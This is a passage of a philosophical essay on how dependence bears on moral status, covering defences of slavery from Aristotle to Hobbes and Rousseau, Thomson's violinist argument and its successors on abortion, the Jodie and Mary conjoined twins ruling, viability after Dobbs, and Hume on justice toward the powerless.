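A low moral status for slaves would not explain why Mann went free. It would have reduced what everyone owed Lydia, but the law punished strangers for the same act. Judges partly had the owner in mind. One reason the court had given for punishing strangers was that a slave who feared attack from every violent passer-by would work less well. That reason would also justify protecting a plough. But the court sentenced Hoover to death for killing a woman he owned, and no court does that to a man who breaks his own plough. The judges in these cases acknowledged that slaves were human beings.

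The law also created much of the slaves' dependence. Mira could own nothing, so she had no lawful way to feed or clothe herself except through Hoover, which made it possible for him to starve her. A master could hardly justify slavery by saying that his slaves could not live without him, because their dependence was a result of slavery.

### Natural slaves

Ruffin offered no moral ground for the master's power, but philosophers had offered several. Aristotle argues in *Politics* that some people are slaves by nature, with enough reason to follow someone else's thinking but not enough to think for themselves. In his view, the master can foresee what both will need, and the slave has the strength to do the work. Aristotle concludes that slavery preserves them both and that the natural slave is better off under a master.

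If there were people like this, they would need someone to plan for them, as a seven-year-old does. This would justify fiduciary authority over them, but not selling them or living off their labour. Aristotle tries to justify such use by treating the slave, like the child, as a part of the master, so that what is good for one is good for the other. This argument works no better for slaves than for children. Hoover lost nothing he seems to have cared about while Mira starved.

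Aristotle's examples suggest that masters depended on slaves at least as much as slaves depended on masters. He says that masters would not need slaves if shuttles could weave by themselves, and that men who can afford it leave a steward in charge of their slaves and spend their time on philosophy or politics. The steward, who in Greece was often a slave himself, planned the work of the entire household. If needing another person's foresight made someone a slave, some of these masters would have been slaves of their stewards.

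It is also unclear how anyone could identify the natural slaves. Aristotle admits that people with slaves' souls often have free men's bodies, and that we cannot see souls. He also concedes that some people were slaves only by law and force, not by nature, and that they share no common interest with their masters. So even if his theory were true, some of the slavery he saw around him would be unjust.

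Rousseau, in *The Social Contract* (1762), says that Aristotle "took the effect for the cause". People born in chains may lose even the wish to escape, and an observer can then mistake the damage for their nature. Rousseau also claims that force made the first slaves and cowardice kept them enslaved. The charge of cowardice is unfair. Slaves in Haiti won their freedom in a revolution that ended in 1804, others planned revolts in Richmond in 1800 and Charleston in 1822, and Lydia ran from Mann although he was about to punish her. North Carolina's legislators do not seem to have believed that slaves were incapable by nature either. In 1830 they made it a crime to teach slaves to read, which would have been pointless if slaves could not reason.

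### Sparing a captive's life

A second defence of slavery starts with capture in war. In *On the Right Over Prisoners of War*, a chapter of his 1625 treatise on the law of war, Hugo Grotius says that people become slaves through human action, not by nature. He reports that under the law of nations, the rules that most peoples accepted, captives in a formally declared war and their descendants became slaves. He explains the rule by saying that captors are less likely to kill prisoners they can keep or sell. The rule therefore looks like a bargain in which the captive gives up his liberty, the victor gives up his right to kill, and both are better off.

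Locke accepts a much narrower version. In "Of Slavery", chapter 4 of the *Second Treatise*, he argues that nobody can become a slave by agreement, because a man has no right to take his own life and cannot hand over a power he does not have. But he can forfeit his life by doing something that deserves death, such as waging an unjust war. His captor may then put off killing him and use his labour instead. Locke says this does the captive no injury, because whenever slavery seems worse than death he can resist his master and be killed. The two remain at war until they agree on limited power for the master and obedience from the captive, who is then no longer a slave in Locke's sense.

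By this test Lydia was not rightly a slave, since nobody claimed she had waged war on Elizabeth Jones. Later in the treatise, Locke says that a conqueror gains no such power over his captives' children. Yet in 1669 he had helped draft a constitution for the colony of Carolina that gave every freeman absolute power over his slaves. Historians still disagree about how large a part he played in drafting it and whether he saw that it conflicted with his argument in the treatise.

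His argument for enslaving guilty captives assumes that anyone who may kill a man may also do anything less bad to him, which is not generally true. A soldier in a firing squad may shoot the condemned man, but he may not first keep him as a servant for twenty years. Killing is permitted for a purpose, which might be defence or punishment, and the captive's labour on a plantation serves neither.

Rousseau denies that the victor has a right to kill captives. In his view, war is a relation between states, and soldiers may kill enemy soldiers only while those soldiers are defending their state. Once they lay down their arms, they are ordinary men again, and nobody may take their lives. A victor who demands a captive's freedom in exchange for his life is therefore offering something the captive already owns. Rousseau also calls the argument circular, because its defenders derive the right to enslave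 from the right to kill, but the victor may kill only when he cannot take the enemy prisoner.

Rousseau thinks that even if the victor had a right to kill the captive, the captive would owe him nothing for being spared. In his view, a victor who takes a lifetime of labour in exchange has found a profitable way of killing the captive, and has done him no favour. This seems exaggerated, since most captives would choose slavery over death and some later escape. But it is enough that the captive owes the victor nothing. If Carl held a knife to Ben's throat and then put it away, Ben would be very relieved, but he would not be in Carl's debt.

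### Submission

Hobbes agrees that victory gives the victor no right. In *Of Dominion Paternal, and Despotical*, he says that dominion over the conquered comes only from their own covenant. To avoid immediate death, the defeated man promises that the victor may use his labour as he pleases, for as long as the victor leaves him his life and the freedom of his body. A captive in chains has promised nothing, so he may justly break out and kill his master or carry him off.

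By this standard, many slaves in the Americas had no duty to obey, because they had arrived in chains and never agreed to anything. Nobody asked Lydia before hiring her out. A Hobbesian could answer that she might have accepted the terms, since she walked about unchained. But a person surrounded by armed men who will hunt her down if she leaves has not shown that she agrees to stay.

If the conquered do promise to obey, Hobbes holds that fear does not make the promise void. He argues that people also set up governments out of fear, so if fear voided promises, no subject would have to obey any government. The only difference he sees is that founders of a state fear one another, while the conquered fear the man they submit to.

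That difference matters more than he allows. A man who falls overboard and promises a passing boatman a fair price for rescue should probably pay it, but he owes nothing to a pirate who threw him into the sea and then offered to pull him out. In both cases he promises because he is afraid of drowning, but the pirate, like the conqueror, created the danger to get the promise. A government might still have a claim to obedience for another reason, such as the protection it gives everyone.

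Hobbes's covenant also gives the master less than Ruffin gave Mann. Elsewhere in *Leviathan*, Hobbes says that nobody can give up the right to defend himself against violence. A servant may therefore run from a man with a gun, even if she has promised to obey him. Hobbes would still say that Mann did Lydia no injury by shooting her, because a servant authorises in advance whatever the master does. This is a strange result, since she did no wrong by running.

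### Force and right

All these arguments try to justify the master by something other than force. He would not need them if force itself could create a right. Rousseau argues that it cannot in "The Right of the Strongest", chapter 3 of the first book of *The Social Contract*.

1. Suppose that force creates right, so that people have a duty to obey whoever is strongest.
2. An effect changes with its cause. When someone stronger comes along, he takes over the right along with the power.
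3. Anyone who can disobey without being punished is then entitled to disobey, and the sensible aim is to become the strongest.
4. Yielding to force is an act of necessity, or at most of prudence, and neither of these is a duty.
5. If force compels us, we do not need a duty to make us obey, and if it does not compel us, on this view we have no duty.
6. So the word "right" adds nothing to the word "force".

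Rousseau illustrates the conclusion with a robber who stops him at the edge of a wood. Rousseau has to hand over his purse because the robber has a pistol. But if he could keep the purse hidden, nobody would think his conscience obliged him to give it up.

The argument is especially awkward for slaveholders. They claimed that a slave who reached Massachusetts still belonged to them, although they no longer had any power over her there. If their right to her had come from force, it would have ended when she escaped, so their claim needed some other basis.

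Purchase could not create the right either. In *State v. Will*, the prosecution argued that the slave trader had acquired absolute authority from an African slaveholder and passed it on to the colonial buyer. But if the first owner held the slave only by force, the last buyer had paid only for the law's help in using that force. He may have bought honestly, as someone may buy a stolen horse, but that gives him a complaint only against the seller. It gives him no claim against the horse's real owner, or against the slave, who was the only one with a claim to begin with.

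A defender of force can answer that rights are useless if nobody enforces them, and that people who talk of such rights are only expressing a wish. Hobbes similarly says that a master's dominion over a person would be "a title, without the effect" if it did not extend to what that person had. The defender could argue that a right not to be shot was no use to Lydia if no court in North Carolina would uphold it, and that a government that could not enforce any of its laws would hardly be a government.

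Enforcement may well be necessary before a right can protect anyone, and a ruler may need power before he can have political authority. Rousseau himself wanted the community to compel citizens who refused to obey its laws. But what is necessary may not be sufficient. A surgeon needs a steady hand, but having one does not entitle anyone to operate. A right can also exist when nobody enforces it. If a debtor flees abroad, he still owes the money, which is why his creditors may collect it when he returns. Lydia's right was of little use to her in 1829, but this was a reason to change the law.

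The defender might reply that Mann at least had a legal right to shoot. After Ruffin's decision he had one in North Carolina, but only in the sense that the courts would not treat the shooting as a crime. Ruffin, who did more than anyone to create that right, thought it had no moral support.

### The kindly master

Ruffin took some comfort in the belief that an owner's financial interest, the affection between people who had grown up together and the disapproval of neighbours all protected slaves, so that courts had less and less need to step in. Suppose he was right about one master, who never strikes his slaves, feeds them well and lets them spend their days as they like. Does this master wrong them?

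Philip Pettit, the best-known contemporary defender of the republican theory of freedom, argues in *Republicanism* (1997) that such slaves are still unfree, because freedom is the absence of domination and their kindly master can still interfere whenever he likes. Many philosophers have instead understood freedom as the absence of interference, which makes it hard to say what these slaves lack. Locke's chapter on slavery describes freedom much as Pettit does, as not being subject to the "inconstant, uncertain, unknown, arbitrary will of another man".

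The slave of such a master, like Ben with Carl, may have to watch what she says. Even if he stays kind, she is not safe, because he can die or fall into debt, and his creditors can have her sold. Elizabeth Jones may have been gentle with Lydia, but Jones's guardian still hired Lydia out to Mann.

The law could also get in the way of kind masters. Quakers in North Carolina sometimes took legal ownership of slaves to let them live almost as free people. In 1827 the state's Supreme Court refused to recognise one such transfer because it thought the arrangement amounted to freeing the slaves without permission. Even with masters who wanted no power over them, these people remained exposed to everyone else's power.

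Pettit's theory explains why owning someone can wrong her even if her owner never harms her. But in *The Impossibility of Republican Freedom* (2017), Thomas Simpson argues that if someone's mere ability to interfere makes us unfree, nobody can ever be free. Any law that restrains a master works only because enough people are willing to uphold it. Those people could together decide to stop, and then do what they liked to anyone. A new law against this would need another group to enforce it, and that group would have the same power.

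Frank Lovett and Pettit replied that a crowd which might form is not yet an agent with power over anyone. It would first have to organise itself, which settled laws and habits make difficult. This seems right about most crowds, though it will not reassure a minority whose neighbours are already organised. Perhaps domination comes in degrees, and depends partly on how much would have to happen before someone could act. Mann only had to lose his temper to shoot Lydia in Edenton, whereas the members of a crowd would have had to find one another, agree on a plan and defy the courts before they could enslave a free citizen there.

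## People kept alive by another person's body

Someone who will die without the use of another person's body has a far better reason for wanting it than a slaveholder seeking profit. Pregnancy is the most common case, and most philosophers who have written about this kind of dependence were arguing about abortion. Much of that argument concerns whether a fetus is a person. In *A Defense of Abortion*, the American philosopher Judith Jarvis Thomson (1971) assumed for the sake of argument that it is one from conception, and asked what would follow. Her question applies to anyone who depends on someone else's body to stay alive.

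### The violinist

Thomson asks the reader to imagine waking up in bed, back to back with an unconscious famous violinist. This report calls the woman in the reader's position Nora. The violinist has a fatal kidney disease, and only Nora has the right blood type to help him. The Society of Music Lovers has therefore kidnapped her and connected his circulatory system to hers, so that her kidneys can clean his blood as well as her own. He will die if she unplugs herself now, but will recover if she stays connected for nine months.

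The hospital director apologises, but tells Nora that she has to stay because the violinist is a person, every person has a right to life, and that right outweighs the right to decide what happens to one's own body. By the same reasoning, she would have to stay for nine years, or until she died. Thomson expects readers to find this outrageous, and takes their outrage as a sign that something is wrong with the director's argument, which is also commonly made against abortion.

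Thomson argues that a right to life does not include a right to everything one needs to live. If she were dying of a fever that only the touch of Henry Fonda's hand could cure, it would be kind of him to fly across the country to help her, but she would have no right to his help. Thomson accepts that Nora kills the violinist if she unplugs herself, and one could object that he has a right not to be killed. But Thomson suggests that the right to life protects people only from unjust killing. Nobody gave the violinist a right to Nora's kidneys, so Nora does him no injustice by taking them back. Thomson admits that this definition risks being circular. It avoids circularity only if we can tell who has a right to the kidneys before we decide whether the killing is unjust, as we can tell who owns the insulin in Ben's kitchen.

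Thomson says it would be indecent of Nora to refuse if the violinist needed only an hour and the hour did her no harm. Even then, Thomson denies that he would have a right to the hour. She compares Nora to a boy who owns a box of chocolates and gives his little brother none. The boy is mean, but he takes nothing that belongs to his brother. If people had a right to help whenever help was easy, she argues, their rights would fade as it became harder to respect them.

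This is probably the least convincing part of her case. If a man steps over a toddler drowning in a puddle, calling him mean seems too weak, because he appears to have wronged the child. Anyone who agrees can say that needing help does create a claim on whoever can give it, but that the claim ends when helping demands too much. The violinist would then have a claim to Nora's hour, though perhaps not to her nine months.

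*My Body, Not My Choice* (2023), an essay on the American Philosophical Association's blog, presents a harder case. Snow has trapped Sarah in a cabin with her baby, and she can keep the baby alive only by breastfeeding until someone digs them out. Most people would say that she must. If they are right, the baby has a claim on Sarah's body, not just her time or money. The essay considers the reply that pregnancy lasts far longer and burdens a woman far more than a few days of breastfeeding, but objects that the burden of breastfeeding also adds up, so a long winter might narrow the gap. However, Sarah is the baby's mother and had already taken on its care, so the case does not show that need alone gives anyone a claim to another person's body. It does make it hard to maintain that nobody can ever have such a claim.

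Thomson adds that Nora has a right to detach herself but no right to the violinist's death. If she unplugs herself and he somehow survives, she may not slit his throat. Her right is over her own kidneys and gives her no authority over him, just as his need gives him none over her.

### The life that the support provides

In *Abortion Bans and Cruelty* (2023), Frances Kamm restates an argument she first made in her 1992 book *Creation and Abortion*. The argument explains more exactly than Thomson does why Nora may free herself even if this means killing the violinist. Wolf's 1993 review of *Creation and Abortion* sets it out in five steps.

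1. The violinist's need for Nora's body gives him no right to it.
2. Nora has no special duty to go on supporting him. This holds even if she volunteered, unless her volunteering stopped someone else from supporting him instead.
3. If she detaches him, he is no worse off than if she had never supported him, since he would then be dead already. He loses only life that her support gives him.
4. The support is burdensome enough to justify killing him to end it. The burden includes the invasion of her body as well as the effort.
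5. Killing him is the only way to end the support that does not cost Nora too much.

Dependence becomes morally relevant in the third step. By the ordinary measure, the violinist is greatly harmed, because he could have lived for decades if Nora had stayed. Kamm instead measures his loss against the condition he would be in without any support. She can do this only because she has already argued, in the first two steps, that he has no right to that support. The argument would not permit Nora to kill a patient in the next bed to free herself, because his own kidneys keep him alive and he would lose a life that does not depend on her.

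Kamm thinks that even some opponents of abortion accept that a fetus does not have a right to its mother's body whatever the cost to her. Catholic moral theology forbids intentionally killing a fetus, but it lets a surgeon remove a pregnant woman's cancerous womb, even though the fetus will die and might have lived if the surgeon had waited. If the fetus had such a right, the woman would have to keep her womb. The Catholic ban on abortion therefore rests on the wrongness of intentional killing. Kamm replies that intentional killing is sometimes permissible, for example against an attacker, and that it can be permissible here because the fetus loses only what it gets from the woman. A Catholic could answer that a fetus, unlike most attackers, is never guilty of anything.

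She does not think that people may kill to stop every kind of optional help. Suppose a rich man is paying for a stranger's treatment, though he has no duty to. If he could get his money back only by killing the patient, he would have to give up the money. The patient would lose only life that the man's help had given him, but that is not enough to justify killing him. There must also be a burden such as the occupation of someone's body.

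The argument is harder to apply to a fetus than to the violinist. He existed before Nora supported him, so we can compare his death with the one he was already facing. A fetus had no earlier condition, so Kamm compares its death with never having existed, though she concedes that we cannot take this literally. Wolf doubts that anyone who believes a fetus is a person would find the comparison plausible. By that standard, parents who killed their ten-year-old could say that he was no worse off than if they had never had him. Kamm could answer that the other steps of her argument do not apply to the boy, because he no longer needs anyone's body to live, but the comparison itself still looks strange.

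### Aid that still needs its supplier

McMahan asks instead whether Nora kills the violinist at all. His test for withdrawing aid distinguishes Carl's failure to deliver insulin from his pouring away the vials. He bases the test on pairs of cases like the following.

In Dutch Boy, a boy sees a crack in a dyke and puts his finger in it to hold back the water. After hours pass and nobody comes, he gets bored and hungry, takes his finger out and leaves, and the flood kills many people in the town. In Pipe Sealer, an earthquake cracks a pipe at a factory, and poison starts to leak into the water supply. A worker seals the pipe, but a year later he comes back and removes the seal, and many people die. Each removes a barrier he had provided himself. But the boy lets the townspeople die, because his barrier lasted only as long as he stood there, while the worker kills his victims, because the seal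 needed nothing more from him.

It also matters who supplied the aid. If a passer-by had dragged the boy away from the dyke, the passer-by would have killed the townspeople.

Nora is in the boy's position because her kidneys have to keep working for the violinist. On McMahan's test, she therefore lets him die when she unplugs herself, although Thomson thought she killed him. A rival musician who crept in and pulled out the tube would kill him. A doctor who did it at Nora's request is harder to classify, but it seems natural to say he acts for her. If Nora had instead given the violinist one of her kidneys, she would kill him by taking it back a year later, because the kidney would no longer need anything from her. By the same test, an abortion that only detaches a fetus might count as letting it die, while one that first attacks its body would be a killing.

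Many people refuse to call unplugging "letting die" because Nora has to act. Bronner (2018), in *Two Ways to Kill a Patient*, argues that the word "killing" has two senses, and that in one of them a doctor who withdraws life-sustaining treatment does not kill the patient. If he is right, some of the disagreement about Nora is about what "killing" means. McMahan himself doubted that the classification could matter much morally. On the last page of his article, he asks whether how an agent brings about a death could really matter more than the whole life that is lost.

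### If Nora stabs him

Both accounts explain why Nora may leave. Do they also give the violinist less protection from her in other ways? Suppose she decides to stay, but in the fourth month she learns that the violinist once cheated her brother, and she stabs the violinist to death. She is not trying to get her kidneys back, and she could have unplugged herself at any time.

Kamm's third step still holds. Without Nora the violinist would have died months ago, so the stabbing deprives him only of life that she was giving him. But the fourth and fifth steps fail, because Nora does not kill him to end the support and could end it another way. McMahan's test gives the same result, but because a stabbing is not a withdrawal of aid. The violinist dies of a wound that Nora inflicted, not of his kidney disease. McMahan has separate doubts about the moral status of beings without developed minds,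 but they do not apply to the violinist, whose status is undisputed.

Killing the violinist with a knife is no less serious than an ordinary murder, even though Nora could have unplugged him that morning and he would be just as dead. She may withdraw her support in order to have her body back, and the knife does not serve that purpose. To think that her freedom to unplug him makes the killing less serious is to repeat Locke's mistake about guilty captives. If she broke his fingers while he lay beside her, nobody would say that he had less to complain of because his blood was passing through her kidneys. He might have more, since he could not move away from her.

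The violinist's dependence on Nora's body can therefore permit her to end the support, and perhaps to kill him if that is the only way to end it. It does not otherwise reduce what he is owed, and it would not excuse a stranger who stabbed him.

### Who caused the need?

Nora did nothing to make the violinist ill or to connect him to herself, but most pregnant women had sex voluntarily, knowing they might conceive. An opponent of abortion can say they are more like someone who ruined the violinist's kidneys, and that anyone who causes a need owes help in meeting it. Thomson noticed that this objection was new, because her opponents had usually stressed that a fetus is a person independent of its mother. In this objection, the fetus's claim comes from its dependence on her.

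Thomson answers with analogies. A woman who opens a window to air a room does not give a burglar who climbs in the right to stay, even though she knew there were burglars about. Nor does she give that right to an innocent person who falls in. Thomson also imagines that people grow from seeds that drift through the air. Someone who does not want children fits the best screens she can buy, but one has a flaw, and a seed takes root in her carpet. Thomson thinks the person who grows there has no right to the house. These analogies are most persuasive when a woman has used contraception. Thomson concedes that in some other cases a fetus may have a right to use its mother's body, but does not settle which ones.

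Harry Silverstein gave a more general reply in 1987, which Boonin (1997) developed in *A Defense of "A Defense of Abortion"*. They distinguish being responsible for someone's existence from being responsible for his needing help, given that he exists.

One argument uses the case of a doctor whose patient is dying of a disease that only one drug can cure. The drug often destroys the kidneys several years later, and the doctor knows that only she will have the right blood type to help if his fail. She gives him the drug, and seven years later his kidneys fail. She is responsible for his still being alive to need help, but she never had a way to keep him both alive and healthy. Most people would not say that she has to spend nine months attached to him so that her kidneys can keep him alive. If she had prescribed the same drug for hiccups, she would have made an otherwise healthy man need her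 help, and she would owe him much more.

Silverstein and Boonin think conception resembles the first prescription. The parents could not have conceived the same child without it needing a womb, so they have not harmed it by making it dependent.

The doctor's case differs from conception in that she rescued someone, and we may excuse her partly out of respect for that. This difference weakens the comparison, but it does not make conception an injury, whereas prescribing the drug for hiccups would be one.

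Newborns are a harder case for the reply. A newborn needs milk, much as a fetus needs a womb, because human beings begin life unable to survive alone. If causing someone to exist in that condition creates no duty, parents seem to owe their newborn no more than a neighbour does. Thomson answers that parents take on a special responsibility when they bring the baby home instead of giving it up for adoption. But courts order men to support children they never wanted or took home, and many people think this is fair. A defender of Boonin can distinguish paying money from giving the use of one's body, since no court would order the father to give the child a kidney.

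That last point also limits the original objection. Suppose a woman ruined the violinist's kidneys by pushing him down a flight of stairs. Judges could make her pay damages or send her to prison, but they would not force her to be connected to him. One can think she morally ought to let him use her kidneys and still think nobody may compel her. The objection also doesn't cover pregnancies that result from rape.

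Kant would reject the distinction between causing existence and causing need, because he thought parents are indebted to their child for bringing it into the world. In his view, it does not matter that they could not have made the child less needy. Boonin and Kant therefore disagree about whether we can owe someone help with a condition that person could never have been without. The case of the doctor does not settle this disagreement, because her patient was once healthy.

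### Jodie and Mary

In September 2000, three English judges had to decide whether one person may continue to be kept alive by another's body, a question judges rarely face. The Court of Appeal's *In re A (Children) (Conjoined Twins)* (2001) gives their reasons.

The twins, whom the court called Jodie and Mary, were born in Manchester on 8 August 2000, joined at the pelvis. Each had her own brain, heart and lungs, but Mary's brain had hardly developed, her heart pumped very little, and her lungs did not work. She lived because Jodie's main artery fed into hers. If she had been born alone, doctors could not have revived her. Jodie was alert and fed well, but her heart was supplying two bodies. A cardiologist expected it to fail within about three to six months, which would kill both girls. Specialists from Great Ormond Street, the London children's hospital, thought the twins might live for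 many months, perhaps even a few years, but not in the long term. If surgeons separated them, Jodie could expect a fairly normal life and Mary would die within minutes.

The parents were devout Roman Catholics who had come from abroad for treatment. They refused to consent to the operation because they saw their daughters as equals and could not agree to kill one even to save the other. The hospital went to court, and a High Court judge, Mr Justice Johnson, allowed it to go ahead. He treated the operation as a withdrawal of Mary's blood supply, much as doctors may withdraw a feeding tube. This is close to McMahan's test, since the supply depended continuously on Jodie's heart.

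The Court of Appeal also allowed the operation but rejected this reasoning. The surgeons would have to cut into Mary and explore her body before they clamped the artery, and Lord Justice Ward thought it "utterly fanciful" to call that an omission. The judges therefore had to justify an act that would end Mary's life, and they did so on different grounds.

Ward insisted that Mary's life had the same value as Jodie's, and rejected Johnson's finding that her remaining months were worth nothing to her. The operation was plainly against Mary's interests. But the doctors owed a duty to each girl and could not fulfil both, so the law had to let them choose the lesser evil. In making that choice, Ward took into account that Jodie's body was keeping Mary alive and that this was harming Jodie. Mary had a right to life, he wrote, but "little right to be alive". He also compared the surgeons to people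 who kill a six-year-old boy because he is shooting at everyone in a school playground. A child that young is not legally to blame, but others may still defend his victims. In Ward's view, Mary was killing Jodie, so the doctors could defend Jodie.

Lord Justice Brooke relied mainly on necessity, a defence that sometimes lets people break the law to prevent something worse. In 1884 an English court had refused this defence to two shipwrecked sailors who had killed and eaten a cabin boy, partly because nobody could be trusted to judge whose life to sacrifice. Brooke thought this worry did not apply to the twins, because Mary's own condition had marked her out for a very early death. He used three requirements from the Victorian jurist Sir James Stephen: the act must be needed to avoid an inevitable and irreparable evil, it must go no further than is reasonably necessary, and the evil it inflicts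 must not be disproportionate to the evil it avoids. Brooke added that the threat did not have to resemble an unjust attack.

Lord Justice Robert Walker, unlike the other two judges, thought that the operation would be in Mary's interests as well as Jodie's. In his view, it would give her bodily integrity, while her continued life brought her no benefit, only possible pain and discomfort. He also thought that her death was not the surgeons' purpose, and that she would die because her own body could not sustain her.

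The parents decided not to appeal. According to *In Re A (Minors) (Conjoined Twins) (No 2)*, the court refused to let the director of a pressure group replace the Official Solicitor, who had represented Mary and saw no prospect of a successful appeal. Surgeons separated the twins that November. Mary died, and Jodie survived.

Mary's dependence carried the most moral weight in Ward's judgment, where it helped to decide the balance against her. But he seems to have cared about it mainly because it endangered Jodie. If Jodie's heart had been strong enough to support both girls for seventy years, Mary would have depended on her just as completely, but Ward's ruling would not have allowed the operation. He limited it to cases in which one person could never live independently, whatever doctors did, and in which that person's continued existence would inevitably kill another within a short time.

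The playground comparison is also doubtful. The boy fires a gun, while Mary did nothing, and Jodie's heart pushed the blood into her. Thomson has a closer case, in which a woman is trapped in a tiny house with a child who is growing so fast that he will soon crush her. She may defend herself even though he is innocent. Thomson thinks a bystander who says he cannot choose between them is not being impartial if the woman owns the house. Likewise, if Smith owns the coat that both he and Jones need to keep from freezing, someone who refuses to choose between them ignores Smith's claim. Ward came close to this thought when he said that Mary was living on borrowed time, all of it borrowed from Jodie.

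Brooke treated Mary's dependence mostly as evidence that she would soon die whatever anyone did. If a tumour had given her equally little time, and she had threatened Jodie in some other way, his three requirements could have led to the same answer. Walker used her dependence to explain what she would die of. His reasoning resembles Kamm's view that a detached person loses only the life that the support was giving, though it fits awkwardly with the fact that the surgeons had to cut Mary open. Bodily integrity is also hard to count as a benefit to Mary because, as Ward pointed out, she would be dead before she could enjoy it.

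None of the three judges gave Mary a lower moral status, and Ward said that the doctors still had to keep her as free from pain as they could for as long as she lived. Their reasoning would not have excused a nurse who smothered Mary out of spite.

### Viability

The court treated Mary as a person with an equal right to life even though she could not breathe on her own. Abortion law has often given more weight to whether a fetus can live apart from another person's body. A fetus is viable when it could survive outside the womb, with medical help if necessary. In *Roe v. Wade* (1973), the United States Supreme Court held that states could not ban abortion before viability in order to protect the fetus, and *Planned Parenthood v. Casey* (1992) kept that rule.

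Dependence continues after viability. A baby born at twenty-five weeks needs constant care and often a machine to help it breathe, but nurses and machines can now do what only one woman could do before. In the same way, a second insulin supplier would let Carl stop without killing Ben.

This is why viability matters in the arguments about Nora. Before viability, a woman cannot stop supporting a fetus without its dying. Afterwards she sometimes can, and Thomson's limit applies, because a right to detach does not include a right to secure the fetus's death. Wolf reports that Kamm explains the line in much the same way, arguing that someone who kills a viable fetus deprives it of life it could have had independently of the woman. The main opinion in *Casey* added that no other line was more workable, and that a woman who had not acted by viability had in a broad sense consented to the state's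 intervention.

The argument from detachment supports a narrower rule than most viability laws impose. It counts against killing a viable fetus that doctors could safely deliver, but it does not show that a woman must stay pregnant for another three months, as many of these laws require. Defenders of the laws can reply that a baby delivered so early may die or be left disabled, and that the woman should stay pregnant to prevent this. But that would be a duty of care, and they would need a separate argument for why it begins at viability and not before.

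The Supreme Court overturned *Roe* and *Casey* in *Dobbs v. Jackson Women's Health Organization* on 24 June 2022, and several states, as Kamm notes, moved at once to ban abortion from conception or a few weeks later. Justice Samuel Alito, who wrote for the majority, objected to the viability line because viability depends on things that have nothing to do with the fetus. Doctors usually put it at about twenty-eight weeks at the time of *Roe*, and at twenty-three or twenty-four by 2022. It also varies with the quality of the nearest hospital. Alito asked whether a fetus in a big American city could have a moral status that an identical fetus in a remote part of a poor country lacked. He added that the line is unclear because doctors can only estimate an individual fetus's chances. Medicine has moved the line since then, and a boy born in Iowa in July 2024 at exactly twenty-one weeks survived.

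Alito's objection is powerful against anyone who thinks that viability raises a fetus's moral status. That view has an odd result, like the idea that Ben's status would change on the day somebody installed an insulin machine in his kitchen. But viability may instead mark a change in what other people can do. If a ferry is the only way off an island, its captain may have a duty to a stranded traveller that he would not have if there were a bridge, though building a bridge would not change the traveller's worth. Kamm explains viability in this way, and if she is right, we should expect the line to vary with place and technology.

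A critic can still ask why a woman who lives near an excellent hospital should lose her freedom to end a pregnancy sooner than a woman who lives far from one. The natural answer is that the first woman's fetus can live without her. If that is the reason, the law should presumably let her deliver it early and leave it in the hospital's care, but it usually does not.

Voters in several states have responded to *Dobbs* by writing viability into their constitutions. Michigan did so in 2022, Ohio in 2023, and Arizona, Missouri and Montana in 2024. Nevada's voters approved a similar amendment in 2024 and must approve it again in November 2026 before it can take effect. Some of the definitions partly meet Alito's complaint about technology. Michigan's depends on whether the fetus is likely to survive without "extraordinary medical measures", so an exceptional rescue at one hospital does not change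 the limit for everyone. Ohio's depends on survival with "reasonable measures". Both leave the decision to the professional treating the woman, so the uncertainty remains. Some campaigners for abortion rights also object to the viability limit, because a woman may learn of a grave fetal condition, or manage to reach a clinic, only after it has passed.

Artificial wombs could make fetuses viable much earlier. In 2017 researchers in Philadelphia reported that they had kept extremely premature lambs alive for up to four weeks in bags of fluid. If a machine could one day take over a human pregnancy at six weeks, a fetus would be viable then. Wolf says Kamm accepts that a woman who refused a safe transfer might then have no right to abort. Thomson's argument leads to the same conclusion, though she recognised that a woman could be devastated by the thought of a child she would never see or hear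 of again. Defending a right to abortion in that case would require a different argument, for instance that an early fetus is not a person. Thomson believed this, but she set it aside to see how far her argument could go without it.

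## People with profound cognitive disabilities: what makes harming them wrong

Philosophers who write about people with profound cognitive disabilities have to address who counts as a person, a question Thomson could leave open because her argument did not depend on the answer. Imagine Edith, who is forty and has had such a disability since birth. She cannot walk or speak, and will always need someone to feed her, wash her and turn her in bed. She feels pain, enjoys music and calms down when she hears a familiar voice. She cannot fight back or tell anyone what happens to her, and she will never repay the people who look after her. Her brother visits her care home every Sunday. One night a care worker called Frank, annoyed by the noise she is making, twists her arm until it breaks.

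Hardly anyone doubts that harming people with profound cognitive disabilities is wrong, but philosophers disagree about why. Some explain the wrong by what Edith could do for or against other people, some by what her own mind is like, and some by her ties with others. We can compare these explanations by asking whether Frank would wrong Edith less by breaking her arm if her brother had died and nobody else cared about her.

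### Hume's powerless creatures

In *Of Justice*, a section of his *Enquiry Concerning the Principles of Morals* (1751), the Scottish philosopher David Hume argues that we value justice only because it is useful to the public. By justice he mainly means respect for property and promises. Such rules would be pointless if everyone had more than enough, or if people cared about strangers as much as about themselves. In a famine or a shipwreck, people could not keep them without endangering their own lives. The rules are useful when goods are limited but not desperately scarce and people are fairly selfish.

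Hume then imagines a species of rational creatures who live among us but are so weak in body and mind that they cannot resist us. However badly we provoke them, they can never make us "feel the effects of their resentment". He thinks that the laws of humanity would bind us to treat these creatures gently, but that we would owe them no justice. They could own nothing, because they would have to hand over whatever we wanted. In Hume's view, rules of justice restrain power that would otherwise cause trouble, and our power over these creatures would never cause us any.

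If this applies to Edith, Frank has been cruel to her but not unjust. *Hume's Humanity and the Protection of the Vulnerable* (Zagorac, 2015) describes Hume's creatures as possible victims of inhumanity but not of injustice. Edith could still matter for her own sake, because Hume understands humanity as concern for the happiness and suffering of others. But Frank would not have violated any right of hers, and even eating her dinner would not be stealing.

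On this view, Edith is outside justice because she is powerless, not because she is dependent. Ben depends on Carl for his insulin, but justice still covers Ben because he can sue or hit Carl. Hume leaves his creatures out because they are powerless, and he would have to do so even if they needed nothing from us.

### What Hume meant

After describing the creatures, Hume mentions three real groups. He says humans are plainly in this position towards animals. Europeans, he says, were "tempted" to imagine they were in it towards American Indians, and abandoned justice and even humanity in dealing with them. He adds that in many countries men keep women in something like slavery, although women can commonly break the men's alliance and win a share of the rights.

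Martha Nussbaum and Brian Barry read Hume's passage as saying that the powerful owe no justice to the weak because the powerful have nothing to gain from cooperating with them. Arthur Kuflik (Hume Studies, 1998) and later Simon Hope objected that Hume thought justice rested on more than self-interest. Limongi (2025), in *Assimetrias de poder e fronteiras da justiça na filosofia de Hume*, agrees with them, pointing out that Hume calls men's rule over women a severe tyranny and is visibly uncomfortable about the treatment of the Indians. In her view, Hume is describing how a society that already has rules of justice may or may not extend them to weaker groups, and he thinks civilisation tends to extend them further.

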